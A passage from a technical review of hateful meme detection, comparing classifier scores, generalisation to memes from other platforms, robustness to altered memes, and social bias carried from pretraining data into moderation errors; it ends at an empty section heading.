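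In Mei and colleagues' comparison, the older models UNITER, Oscar and ERNIE-ViL each had an AUROC of about 79 as single models. Fine-tuned large multimodal models did much better, with 86.6 for the 80-billion-parameter Flamingo and 85.3 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. The retrieval-trained system beat both and is about a two-hundredth of Flamingo's size.

### Large multimodal models that answer in words

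A large multimodal model can serve as a classifier without a new output layer. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the model's last layer turns the vector of the final input token into probabilities for every word in its vocabulary, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct label, "hateful" or "benign". The paper's system, RA-HMD, instead trains a classifier and a search for similar memes on the model's internal vectors. Built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, it reached 80.8% accuracy, five percentage points more than the same model with ordinary fine-tuning.

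The 2025 system ExPO-HM was the first to write an explanation before its verdict without losing accuracy. Mei and colleagues built it on the same Qwen model in three steps.

The model first learns a short policy manual, which defines each type of attack and each protected group, by naming the right entries for each meme. During reinforcement learning, it then writes several explanations with verdicts for each meme. Each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In the first half of this phase, the model practises only on types of attack and target groups. In the second half, half of the examples are simple hateful-or-benign questions.

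The third step is an extra reward for decisiveness. After the model has written an explanation, the program measures the entropy of its verdict, which is near zero if the model is almost certain and larger if it wavers. The extra reward favours certainty when the verdict is right and doubt when it is wrong. With one point for the right format, one for the right answer and the published settings for the extra part, the totals for a yes-or-no question are:

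| | Model gives its verdict a probability of 0.99 | Model gives its verdict a probability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Wrong verdict | 0.95 | 1.2 |

A confident error earns least, so the model learns to keep its certainty for explanations that lead to the right answer.

On the seen test set, reinforcement learning without these three additions gave a macro-F1 of 74.5, slightly below the 75.0 of plain fine-tuning without explanations. The policy manual raised it to 75.8, the ordering of the tasks to 78.4 and the extra reward to 81.1. Human raters also found the explanations more helpful, with the rating rising from 1.6 to a still modest 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

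ProKDA, the 2026 system by Xu and colleagues whose three training stages the first section outlined, gets its background knowledge from Wikipedia. One copy of GPT-4o writes one or two search queries for each training meme, and another uses the results to explain what the text and picture convey separately and together. Qwen2.5-VL first learns to write these explanations, then to give verdicts without them. In the last stage, it trains again on the memes where its verdict had a probability below 0.6. The test memes, 500 hateful and 500 harmless, match the seen test set in size and balance.

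| Stages of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 63.4% |
| background knowledge only | 74.7% |
| verdicts only | 75.6% |
| background knowledge, then verdicts | 81.9% |
| verdicts, then the uncertain memes | 80.4% |
| all three | 83.5% |

Learning the background first added 6.3 points to ordinary fine-tuning. No other change that this table tests on top of the verdicts added more. This fits the earlier finding that the models of 2020 failed on memes whose people and symbols they could not identify. The knowledge has to be in the model's weights before the test because the program does not search Wikipedia for new memes.

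With ordinary fine-tuning, a later general multimodal model reached 75.6% accuracy, about the same as the 75.4% Muennighoff's 2020 ensemble reached on the seen test set. Switching to the newer model therefore gained little accuracy by itself, and most of the later gain came from how researchers trained it.

ProKDA still misses hateful memes whose target is only implied. One such meme shows two people in a kitchen with text about "vegetable soup", in which "vegetable" insults people with intellectual disabilities. The original Qwen model, the version with background knowledge and the finished system all classified it as harmless.

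Single models of this kind also do well on two related tasks. MAMI, a SemEval-2022 task on detecting misogynous memes, has 10,000 training and 1,000 test memes. Xu and colleagues list macro-F1 scores of 81.0 for RA-HMD, 82.3 for ExPO-HM and 83.1 for ProKDA, all single fine-tuned models. The other task comes from WOAH 2021, a workshop on online abuse, whose organisers added labels for the type of attack and the protected group to the Hateful Memes data. One entry that Kumar and Nandakumar describe concatenated CLIP's image and text vectors and trained a simple classifier for each type of label, without ensembling. On the unseen development memes, Mei and colleagues later raised micro-F1 from 64.7 with plain fine-tuning to 75.6 for the type of attack, and from 71.1 to 77.2 for the group.

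### Where the scores stand

The results below are not a single ranking, because recent papers on large multimodal models report accuracy and macro-F1 and leave out AUROC.

| System | Memes | AUROC | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff's 19 models (2020) | test, seen | 82.5 | 75.4% | – |
| Hate-CLIPper (2022) | test, seen | 85.8 | – | – |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned (2023) | test, probably seen | 85.3 | 77.3% | – |
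| Retrieval-guided training (2023) | test, probably seen | 87.0 | 78.8% | – |
| RA-HMD (2025) | test, seen | – | 80.8% | 80.1 |
| ExPO-HM (2025) | test, seen | – | – | 81.1 |
| ProKDA (2026) | test, apparently seen | – | 83.5% | 83.4 |
| GatedCLIP (2026) | development, seen | 66 | 59% | – |

The highest AUROC is 87.0, from retrieval-guided training, and the highest accuracy is 83.5%, from ProKDA. That accuracy is 1.2 points below the human annotators' 84.7%, a gap no larger than the standard error on 1,000 memes. A single model now agrees with the official labels about as often as trained people do, at least on this set. But in one in five of the set's hateful memes, the text or the picture is hateful on its own, which makes the set easier in that respect than the one used to decide the prizes. The memes have also been available since 2020, so some may have been in the pretraining data of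 recent general models.

Although the Qwen model behind ProKDA is a single model, it has about 7 billion parameters, more than the roughly 3 billion in HateDetectron's 27 VisualBERTs combined. The retrieval-trained system, with roughly 400 million parameters, is a fairer example of one small model beating many.

Combining these newer models would probably still help. If five retrieval-trained systems had errors as strongly correlated as Kingsterdam's UNITERs, averaging them would raise the AUROC from 87.0 to about 88.6. This figure is a calculation, because the published scores are for single models. A mixture of CLIP-based and language-based systems might gain more, because their pretraining differs more. But a gain of one or two points is now small compared with the gains from a better pretrained model or better training. In 2020 the entrants could all use the same published models, so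 combining them was one of the few ways left to get ahead.

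## How performance holds up on other memes

On Facebook AI's test memes, the best single models now match the official labels about as often as trained annotators do. But Facebook AI made all of those memes with one library of stock photographs and one tool for laying text over them. How well a model judges the memes that users upload to a platform depends on which features it relies on, and some features that help on the test memes are peculiar to this dataset.

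### Words and pictures

Because UNITER had trouble with swapped pictures, Lippe and colleagues inferred that it relied mostly on the words. Das, Wahi and Li (2020) also concluded, in *Detecting Hate Speech in multi-modal Memes*, that most of the published baselines favoured the text. They also noticed that annotators had often made a hateful meme harmless by replacing its text with a plain description of the picture. A model can therefore score higher by learning that text describing its picture is harmless. Zhu's reuse of UNITER's matching layer benefits from this pattern. But the text of ordinary harmless memes rarely describes the picture, so this rule would probably produce false alarms on social media.

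Hee, Lee and Chong (2022) came to the opposite conclusion about text in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*. They computed gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in an input would affect the model's output. They normalised the gradients, summed them separately over the words and the image regions of each meme, and averaged the totals over 500 memes. The averages were 3.1 for the text and 6.4 for the picture in VisualBERT pretrained on COCO, and 3.1 and 4.1 in ViLBERT pretrained on Conceptual Captions.

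These totals depend on the number of inputs. Each picture supplied 100 regions, while a meme's text averaged 14 words, and Hee and colleagues mention this imbalance as a possible explanation. Dividing VisualBERT's totals by these counts gives about 0.22 per word and 0.06 per region. On average, a word therefore mattered more than a region, even though the whole picture mattered more than the text.

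Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, avoided most of this imbalance by cutting each picture into roughly as many patches as the text had tokens. They used Shapley values, where a word's value is the average change in the model's output when that word is added to a random selection of the other words and patches. Text accounted for 83% of the total. The classifier used late fusion, so this result may not apply to UNITER or VisualBERT.

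The most direct evidence on the competition models comes from Miyanishi and Nguyen (2023), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*. They took Muennighoff's VisualBERT, Oscar and UNITER and compared the scores for 162 hateful memes with the scores for harmless copies. Their measure is the score of the hateful meme minus the scores of two copies, one with a new picture and one with a new text:

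effect = f(hateful) − f(new picture) − f(new text)

If a model gives the hateful meme 0.8 and each copy 0.2, the effect is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. A model that ignored the picture would also give 0.8 to the copy with the new picture, and the effect would fall to −0.2. Most of the memes had only one genuine copy, so Miyanishi and Nguyen used randomly chosen pictures or texts to make the missing one.

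VisualBERT's effect depended most on whether the genuine copy had a new picture or a new text. Miyanishi and Nguyen measured how much attention between words, between image regions, and between words and regions contributed to each prediction. In Oscar and UNITER, the part of the meme that had changed contributed most. In VisualBERT, attention involving text dominated in both cases, and did so even more when they replaced its weights with those of a BERT pretrained only on text. They conclude that the bias toward text comes from pretraining. This is consistent with how VisualBERT's developers pretrained it, using relatively few captions and masking only words, not image regions.

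The attention scores predict the effect well for VisualBERT, with an AUROC of 94, but less well for UNITER (74) and poorly for Oscar (61). The explanation is therefore less certain for UNITER and Oscar. If it is correct, UNITER's difficulty with new pictures comes more from misinterpreting them than from ignoring them.

### People and symbols the models do not recognise

Lippe and colleagues examined the errors of one of their best ensembles and found that the hateful memes it missed were hateful only when text and picture were combined. The ensemble also failed to identify the Ku Klux Klan and various symbols. Many of its false alarms were memes that would have been hateful with a different text or picture. The models could apparently detect the typical elements of a hateful meme but not the meaning of a particular combination.

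This is largely because the detector's training labels and the pretraining captions identify few people or symbols, so a picture of a Klansman may reach the transformer as a person in white clothing. Fine-tuning on 8,500 memes can teach the model only about people and symbols that appear in those memes, and only if the region features preserve enough detail to tell them apart.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge in *Text or Image?* with 100 hateful memes that showed well-known figures. They made one set of copies in which they swapped the figure for another, such as Anne Frank for Adolf Hitler, and a second set in which they changed the text. The late-fusion classifier, trained on Facebook AI's memes, scored a macro-F1 of 0.75 on the copies with new texts but only 0.43 on those with new pictures.

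They then added a caption of the picture and the person's name to each text, but the scores barely changed, to 0.72 and 0.41. A version trained with captions did worse than the original on both sets, and the additions raised its scores by at most 0.02. Adding a name to the input is evidently not enough if the model has not learned to use it. Zhu's entity labels, which did help VL-BERT, were in the input during fine-tuning too.

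Fine-tuning teaches models some associations between words and images. Hee and colleagues found attention heads in VisualBERT that linked pieces of the word "dishwasher", a sexist term for women, to image regions showing a woman. The same link contributed to a false positive on a meme with a woman and the words "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker". The meme is officially labeled harmless, but many readers would call it sexist, so the label may be wrong.

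### Memes from Pinterest and 4chan

*Memes in the Wild* compared Facebook AI's memes with 2,840 images from Pinterest. A classifier sorted 77% of the Pinterest images as traditional memes, 15% as text on a plain background and 7% as screenshots, such as pictures of conversations. All of Facebook AI's memes are traditional, although the classifier wrongly put 4% of them in the other groups. Faces appeared in 72% of Facebook AI's memes, but in only 52% of the hateful Pinterest memes and 39% of the harmless ones.

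The wording also differed. A simple program using only the words could tell which collection a meme came from 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of that success came from garbled text, because Pinterest does not supply the wording of its memes and the team had to extract it from the images.

The accuracy of text extraction also depends on where the memes come from. The team tested extraction programs with image filters tuned to either Pinterest's or Facebook AI's memes, and compared the output with manual transcriptions of 100 memes from each source. The best combination of program and filter for Pinterest scored 0.67 out of 1 for similarity to the manual transcriptions, but 0.32 on Facebook AI's memes.

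The team took classifiers trained on Facebook AI's memes and tested them under three conditions to separate the effect of bad text from that of different memes. The scores are F1 for the hateful class, which combines the share of flagged memes that are hateful with the share of hateful memes that the classifier flags.

| Classifier | Facebook AI's memes, supplied text | Facebook AI's memes, extracted text | Pinterest memes, extracted text |
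|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Late fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Joined image and text vectors | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT, an early-fusion model | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| CLIP's image network with a trained output layer | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

Bad text accounts for the whole drop for the text-only model and less than a quarter of the drop for late fusion. The CLIP classifier, which receives no extracted text, did slightly better on Pinterest. The team attributes this to CLIP's much larger pretraining corpus.

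These figures are weak evidence about the size of the problem. The team labelled each Pinterest meme by the search term that returned it, so any meme found by searching for sexist memes, for instance, counted as hateful. Because 37% of the memes were labelled hateful, a program that flags every meme would score 0.54, higher than every classifier in the table except CLIP. The comparison also leaves out VisualBERT and UNITER.

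In *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned UNITER on Facebook AI's memes with Muennighoff's settings and tested it on 1,751 memes from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Its AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. It caught 24% of the 750 hateful memes, and 46% of the memes it flagged were harmless. The team had corrected the extracted text by hand, so text-extraction errors do not explain the poor result.

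UNITER's design does not explain its poor results on 4chan memes. When Jennifer and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 2,000 memes from 4chan instead, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 on other memes from the same board. That score suggests that hateful and harmless memes on the board differ in some obvious way. UNITER learned this difference easily from the 4chan examples but had learned almost nothing about it from Facebook AI's memes.

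Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Text or Image?* across three collections: Facebook AI's memes, the misogynous memes of MAMI, and HarMeme, which has about 3,500 social media memes on Covid-19 and US politics. VisualBERT, trained on Facebook AI's memes, had a macro-F1 of 0.66 on that collection, 0.60 on MAMI and 0.44 on HarMeme. UNITER scored 0.64, 0.54 and 0.57. VisualBERT did barely better on HarMeme than a classifier that called every meme harmless, which would score about 0.43.

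They then trained a BERT on 107,000 social media posts without pictures. It averaged 0.51 across the three collections, against 0.52 for VisualBERT and 0.55 for UNITER when each had been trained on a different collection. They infer from this that only the text component carries over to new kinds of memes. The evidence does not quite support "only", because their BERT was trained on about ten times as many examples as the meme models, and two models can reach equally poor scores for different reasons.

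### Altered pictures and text

Users can also alter a meme on purpose to avoid detection. In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) applied nine simple alterations to the text or picture of test memes, none of which required knowledge of the model. They extracted the text from the altered images, as a platform would have to. The table gives the average percentage drop in macro-F1 across the nine alterations.

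| Collection | UNITER | VisualBERT | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook AI's memes | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| MAMI | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| HarMeme | 9.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

Changes to the picture lowered scores more than changes to the text, and the worst one lowered VisualBERT's score on HarMeme by 28%. Some changes to the text raised scores slightly. The small drops on Facebook AI's memes are weak evidence of robustness, because UNITER's macro-F1 started at only 63.5 there, against 78.5 on HarMeme, and so had much less room to fall.

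*HateProof* tests two defences on UNITER. The first trains the model on distorted copies of memes, teaching it to give each copy a vector close to the original's, and the second uses VILLA's adversarial training. The paper also averages the predictions of the two resulting models.

On Facebook AI's memes, where the alterations had done the least damage, this average more than made up for the loss. On HarMeme it recovered 0.9 of the 9.9 points lost, and on MAMI it increased the loss from 3.0% to 5.2%. The team suspects that MAMI's pictures were too poor in quality for the training to help.

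### Large multimodal models on unfamiliar memes

Large multimodal models might adapt better than the models of 2020 because they learn from far more varied data. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, using LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, as well as the CLIP classifier with retrieval-guided training. The figures are AUROCs.

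| Model | Test memes | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on Facebook AI's memes | Fine-tuned on the tested collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | HarMeme | 71.4 | 61.9 | 91.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | MAMI | 67.6 | 69.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | HarMeme | 61.1 | 61.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | MAMI | 67.2 | 66.4 | 77.7 |
| CLIP with retrieval-guided training | HarMeme | – | 64.3 | 91.8 |
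| CLIP with retrieval-guided training | MAMI | – | 67.8 | 89.4 |

Fine-tuning on Facebook AI's memes barely helped the large models on the other two collections, and it made LLaVA worse on HarMeme. Part of the gap comes from differences in labeling. HarMeme's annotators labeled memes as harmful, which can include mockery of a politician, but Facebook AI's definition excludes such mockery unless it concerns a protected characteristic. Even a model that had learned Facebook AI's definition perfectly would therefore lose points on HarMeme.

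As a remedy, Mei and colleagues propose combining an earlier version of RA-HMD with a vote among similar labelled memes. The vote requires labelled examples of the new kind of meme. With this method, LLaVA reached 89.5 on HarMeme and 80.0 on MAMI after training on Facebook AI's memes. When trained on HarMeme instead, it reached only 74.2 on Facebook AI's memes, compared with 89.7 when trained on them.

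Newer designs have brought modest gains on such tests. Sharma and Patil trained classifiers on PrideMM, a collection of memes about the LGBTQ+ movement, and tested them on Facebook AI's memes. Their own classifier beat the strongest rival by 2.7 AUROC points. In *SAFE-MEME*, Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty (2024) built one dataset of ordinary memes and one of confounding memes. The better of their two systems matched GPT-4o only on the ordinary memes.

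*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace models' errors to the type of rhetoric or the target group. It uses 500 meme templates that illustrate 25 rhetorical functions, such as irony, visual metaphor or speech that criticises hate. Each template has a version for each of ten target groups, and only the group changes between versions. This gives 5,000 memes, two thirds of them hateful. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the models.

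| Model | Facebook AI's test memes | FBHM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 8 billion parameters, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned on Facebook AI's memes | 74.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.0 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 73.6 | 50.2 |
| Qwen-3, fine-tuned on Facebook AI's memes, then steered | 76.0 | 74.5 |

Labelling every FBHM meme hateful would give a macro-F1 of 40. Fine-tuning raised Qwen-3's score on Facebook AI's memes by almost six points but left its FBHM score almost unchanged.

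Bhaskar and colleagues take this as proof that the models learn shortcuts specific to a dataset. But FBHM is harder than ordinary traffic because the team chose structures that current models consistently mishandle. The scores show that these weaknesses exist but not how often they matter on a platform. The test also covered only open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two of OpenAI's smaller models, so the largest models may do better.

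The steered model in the last row makes a small correction to a frozen Qwen-3 by adding one trained vector to each layer's output. These vectors have about 131,000 numbers in total and were trained on 500 FBHM memes made from 50 templates that were not in the test. Fine-tuning a small set of additional weights on the same 500 memes gave only 46.3, and showing the model 32 examples in the prompt gave 49.1.

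Such a small addition can hardly contain much knowledge about the world, so Qwen-3 probably already represented most of what it needed but did not use it in its verdicts. The gains were not universal, but InternVL-3.5, another open model, rose by 5 to 11 points.

Qwen-3, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini all missed hate phrased as irony or as a reversal of what the author meant. They also flagged harmless memes that mentioned a group in distorted lettering or quoted hostile words to criticise them. Steering reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

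Some failures still come from a lack of knowledge. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked four older models, LLaVA-7B, Qwen2, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, to classify 500 of Facebook AI's memes and justify each classification. All four judged a meme mocking a child with cancer to be harmless because they took the joke literally.

The models also sometimes reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme, but it cited the meme's harmless template as the problem and ignored the hateful phrase. LLaVA based another correct verdict on words that did not appear in the meme.

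### Ensembles on unfamiliar memes

None of these studies compares an ensemble trained on Facebook AI's memes with its own members on memes from elsewhere. Jennifer and colleagues rebuilt HateDetectron's vote of 27 VisualBERTs, but they included hateful 4chan memes in its training data and reported no scores for its individual members. Their average of UNITER and Oscar, trained and tested on 4chan memes, had the same AUROC as UNITER alone. *HateProof* compared an ensemble with its two members on altered memes. The ensemble beat the better member by 0.3 to 0.9 points on average, while the alterations had lowered scores by up to ten points.

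The formula for the variance of an average suggests that ensembling would help little on new sources. Suppose that several models each have an AUROC of 0.56 on 4chan memes, as UNITER did, and that their errors correlate at 0.6, the estimate for Muennighoff's varied ensemble. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, averaging even an unlimited number of such models would raise the AUROC to only about 0.58.

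The models' errors may also be more correlated on unfamiliar memes. Most of the 2020 models used region features from similar detectors trained on Visual Genome, started from BERT and learned from overlapping sets of captions. If a detector registers a symbol only as a piece of cloth, the models that use its features get no information about the symbol. The possibility of higher correlation is an inference from how developers built the models, and nobody appears to have measured error correlations on memes from a new source.

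Two findings suggest that the models would not all fail on the same memes. According to Miyanishi and Nguyen, VisualBERT relied on text in cases where Oscar and UNITER responded to the picture. The competition also provided a partial test. Lippe and colleagues report that 674 of the 2,000 unseen test memes were harmless ones that the organisers had selected because VisualBERT misclassified them. The three winners with scores on both test sets nevertheless did better on the unseen set than on the seen one, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The memes that VisualBERT had misclassified therefore did not drag down ensembles built largely on other models. All of these memes still came from Facebook AI's annotators and Getty's photographs, so the result is little evidence of how the ensembles would perform on uploads from Pinterest or 4chan.

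## Social bias from pretraining data to moderation decisions

A classifier that judges unfamiliar memes badly may also be less accurate on memes about some groups than others. It can miss attacks on a group or flag harmless memes because they mention or show that group. Several steps connect an unbalanced collection of photographs to a wrongly flagged meme, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

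### Who appears in the training data

*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) used crowd workers to label the apparent gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO photographs. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) did the same for 35,347 people in Conceptual Captions. Three workers judged each person. Both studies used a six-step scale for skin colour and counted the first three steps as lighter.

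| | COCO | Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.4% | 63.6% |
| Women | 23.7% | 35.1% |
| Lighter skin | 61.0% | 79.7% |
| Darker skin | 8.1% | 15.7% |
| Men for each woman | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lighter-skinned people for each darker-skinned one | 7.5 | 5.1 |

Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions is more unbalanced than COCO because its gaps in percentage points are larger (28.5 against 23.7 for gender, 64 against 52.9 for skin). But in COCO the workers could not determine the gender of more than a quarter of the people, which lowers both shares and narrows the gap between them. The ratios in the last two rows avoid this problem, and by that measure COCO is more unbalanced. Both collections are far from balanced, but the open-web pictures do not look worse than the hand-annotated ones.

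The imbalance grows when race and gender combine. Only 226 of the 15,762 COCO photographs in the audit show a darker-skinned woman. In the Conceptual Captions sample, 13,651 people are white men and 823 are Black women. Still, at the same rate, the 2.1 million pictures that Garcia and colleagues downloaded would include very roughly 18,000 Black women, which is probably enough for a model to learn to recognise them. How each group is depicted and described may matter more than how many of its members appear. In Conceptual Captions, 43% of the women are posing and 5% are doing sport, compared with 21% and 27% of the men.

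Zhao and colleagues estimate that COCO annotators mentioned race for 0.54% of the people who appear Black and 0.03% of those who appear white, so whiteness is the unstated default in the captions. A search for profane words found 1,691 uses, in 0.4% of the training captions, including racial, homophobic and sexist slurs. Of the six captioning systems that Zhao and colleagues trained on COCO, the three newest, including Oscar, learned to produce some offensive language.

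*Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) reports 111,286 questions about men and 56,013 about women in Visual Genome. The count excludes the dataset's picture descriptions, the part that UNITER's developers used. In VQA, whose questions LXMERT's developers did use, "skateboarding" is the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women, or about seven times as often for men after allowing for the greater number of questions about them. Annotators fall back on preconceptions when the picture cannot settle a question, and Hirota and colleagues noticed that stereotyped answers cluster around such questions, for example "What is the woman thinking?"

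None of these counts covers the books and Wikipedia articles used to pretrain BERT, whose weights nearly all the meme models started from. The influence of that text appears only indirectly, in tests that compare a vision-language model with BERT.

### Testing pretrained models for stereotypes

Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, adapted a test for word embeddings to VisualBERT and ViLBERT. The original test asks whether words for men lie closer than words for women to one set of attributes, such as "lawyer", than to another, such as "teacher". For a word w and attribute sets A and B, the association is

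s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over A) − (average of cos(w, b) over B)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The effect size d is the average association of the words for men minus that of the words for women, divided by the standard deviation over all these words. Suppose the associations with "lawyer" over "teacher" are 0.20 for "man", 0.10 for "he", −0.10 for "woman" and 0.00 for "she". The averages are 0.15 and −0.05, and the standard deviation is 0.13, so d is about 1.5. A model without the stereotype would have a d near zero.

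In a vision-language model, the vector for "lawyer" also depends on the accompanying picture. Ross and colleagues used this to test whether seeing a woman lawyer weakens the stereotype. Their first test pools pictures of male and female lawyers and teachers. Their second compares "woman" only with vectors for "lawyer" and "teacher" computed beside pictures of women in those jobs, and "man" only with those computed beside pictures of men. If the pictures corrected the stereotype, d would fall towards zero in the second test. The table gives d for the word vectors, with pictures from Google Images.

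| Association | VisualBERT, all pictures | VisualBERT, matching pictures | ViLBERT, all pictures | ViLBERT, matching pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women with occupations | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Men and women with career or family | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Black and white women's names with anger | −0.20 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 1.61 |

Pictures of women at work hardly changed the occupational stereotype. On the third test, for the stereotype of the angry Black woman, ViLBERT's association became much stronger when the pictures matched the names. Ross and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mostly from language rather than vision.

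The results depend a good deal on the pictures, though. With photographs from COCO, VisualBERT's occupational effect at the word level was −0.07 instead of 0.91. Ross and colleagues could run only two of their tests on COCO and Conceptual Captions, because neither collection had enough pictures of some groups. According to the *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023), later work found this kind of association test unsuitable for vision-language models.

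Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, examine VL-BERT's predictions directly rather than distances between vectors. They hide the name of an object in a caption such as "The person is carrying a purse" and look at the probability the model gives to the missing word. For a photograph of a man with a purse, VL-BERT gave "purse" a probability of 0.0018 and "briefcase" 0.4944. For a photograph of a woman with a briefcase, it gave "purse" 0.084 and "briefcase" 0.067. In both cases, the model gave the stereotypical object a higher probability than the object shown.

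To measure this over many captions, they compare the probability of the object E when the text or picture contains a person of gender g with its probability for a neutral person:

S(E, g) = ln [ P(E | g) / P(E | neutral) ]

The bias score for an object is its value for women minus its value for men. Each value is the natural log of the ratio between the object's probability after "woman" or "man" and its probability after "person". If "purse" had a probability of 0.20 after "woman", 0.10 after "person" and 0.02 after "man", the two values would be 0.69 and −1.61, and the bias would be 2.30. Srinivasan and Bisk examined six objects closely, with only twelve photographs for each, and then 40 objects using captions alone. For most of the 40, the direction of the bias matched the stereotype.

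Srinivasan and Bisk's comparison of VL-BERT with BERT separates the effect of the text from that of the image-caption pairs. BERT, which was trained only on text, already linked "cat" with women and "cigar" with men. Both links were weaker in VL-BERT, while most objects became more strongly associated with men. A caption collection with nearly twice as many men as women could well cause such a shift, but they did not test this.

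### Errors after training on memes

These tests cover pretrained models, which moderators don't use directly. Tests of fine-tuned models need to check whether a word or face that identifies a group raises the hatefulness score of a harmless meme.

In one example from Hee and colleagues, VisualBERT classified a meme with the text "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries" as hateful, although its official label is harmless. They traced the prediction to individual words and found that "Islamic" raised the score. The attention maps showed little connection between the word and any part of the picture, so they suspect that this bias involves only the text. The false alarm about the dishwasher and the sandwich maker, described above, by contrast involved a link between a word and the woman in the photograph. These are two examples, and Hee and colleagues give no error rates by group.

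Such a bias can arise even from accurate labels. Suppose a group's name occurs in 5% of hateful training memes and 2% of harmless ones. If 36% of all the memes are hateful, then 58% of those containing the name are hateful. A model with no other information about a meme containing the name would do best to score it 0.58, above the usual cut-off of 0.5. Benign confounders counteract this when they pair the sentence from a hateful meme with a picture that makes the meme harmless. But most of the hateful training memes are hateful through their text alone, so no harmless meme can contain the same sentence.

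FBHM, the template collection described in the previous section, allows a cleaner comparison because Bhaskar and colleagues changed only the target group between versions of a meme. The ten groups are Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. With 32 examples in the prompt, Qwen-3's macro-F1 was around 40 to 50 and varied irregularly from group to group. One of the largest clusters of false alarms contained memes that criticise hatred, with texts of the form "when u hate" followed by a group's name. Bhaskar and colleagues call this the pattern that matters most for fairness. These false alarms silence people who defend a group, and the group's name helps to trigger them.

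Steering brought Qwen-3's macro-F1 to between 70 and 80 for all ten groups, which Bhaskar and colleagues take as a sign of unbiased behaviour. But a classifier can have equal macro-F1 for two groups and still make different errors on them. Suppose each group has 100 hateful and 100 harmless memes, and the classifier misses 30 hateful memes and flags 10 harmless ones for the first group, but misses 10 and flags 30 for the second. Macro-F1 is about 80 for both, yet harmless memes about the second group are removed three times as often. Detecting such a difference requires separate false-alarm and miss rates for each group.

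### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over to the classifier built on it. The evidence is divided, but if the hypothesis is true, a platform could audit the published weights once and predict the harm.

In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) measured bias amplification, the extent to which a model exaggerates a pattern in its data, in LXMERT and two later models, ALBEF and BLIP. For example, if skateboards appear with 10% of the men and 2% of the women in a collection, and the model predicts them for 13% of the men and 1% of the women, the changes of 3 points and 1 point both widen the gap, and the average amplification is 2 points. Before fine-tuning, they measured amplification by hiding gendered words, including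 pronouns, and having the model fill them in. After fine-tuning, they measured it on question answering, visual reasoning and retrieval. Amplification before fine-tuning was independent of amplification after it.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports broadly similar results for text classifiers that guess occupations from biographies and ones that detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the final bias. However, changing the associations in that data only sometimes altered the classifier's behaviour, and only for models without pretraining. Pretraining may therefore make a classifier harder to correct even if it is not the main source of the bias.

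By contrast, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), which includes hate speech detection among its four tasks, first fine-tunes a language model with an extra objective that penalises bias. It then gives the model a new output layer and fine-tunes it on another task without that objective. According to Cabello and colleagues, the benefit of the first stage carries over to the second.

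These findings can be reconciled. Tests on a pretrained model measure associations, such as between men and skateboards, that the later task may never use. Training against bias on one hate speech task changes how the model uses group names when it judges hostility, and a second hate speech task depends on that too. Cabello and colleagues also found that an extra round of pretraining on gender-neutral captions reduced the differences between groups after fine-tuning, so pretraining does matter in some way. Even so, a low score on a stereotype test gives little assurance that a meme classifier is unbiased. None of these experiments used memes, so how far their results apply to memes is a matter of judgement.

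### What averaging does to a shared bias

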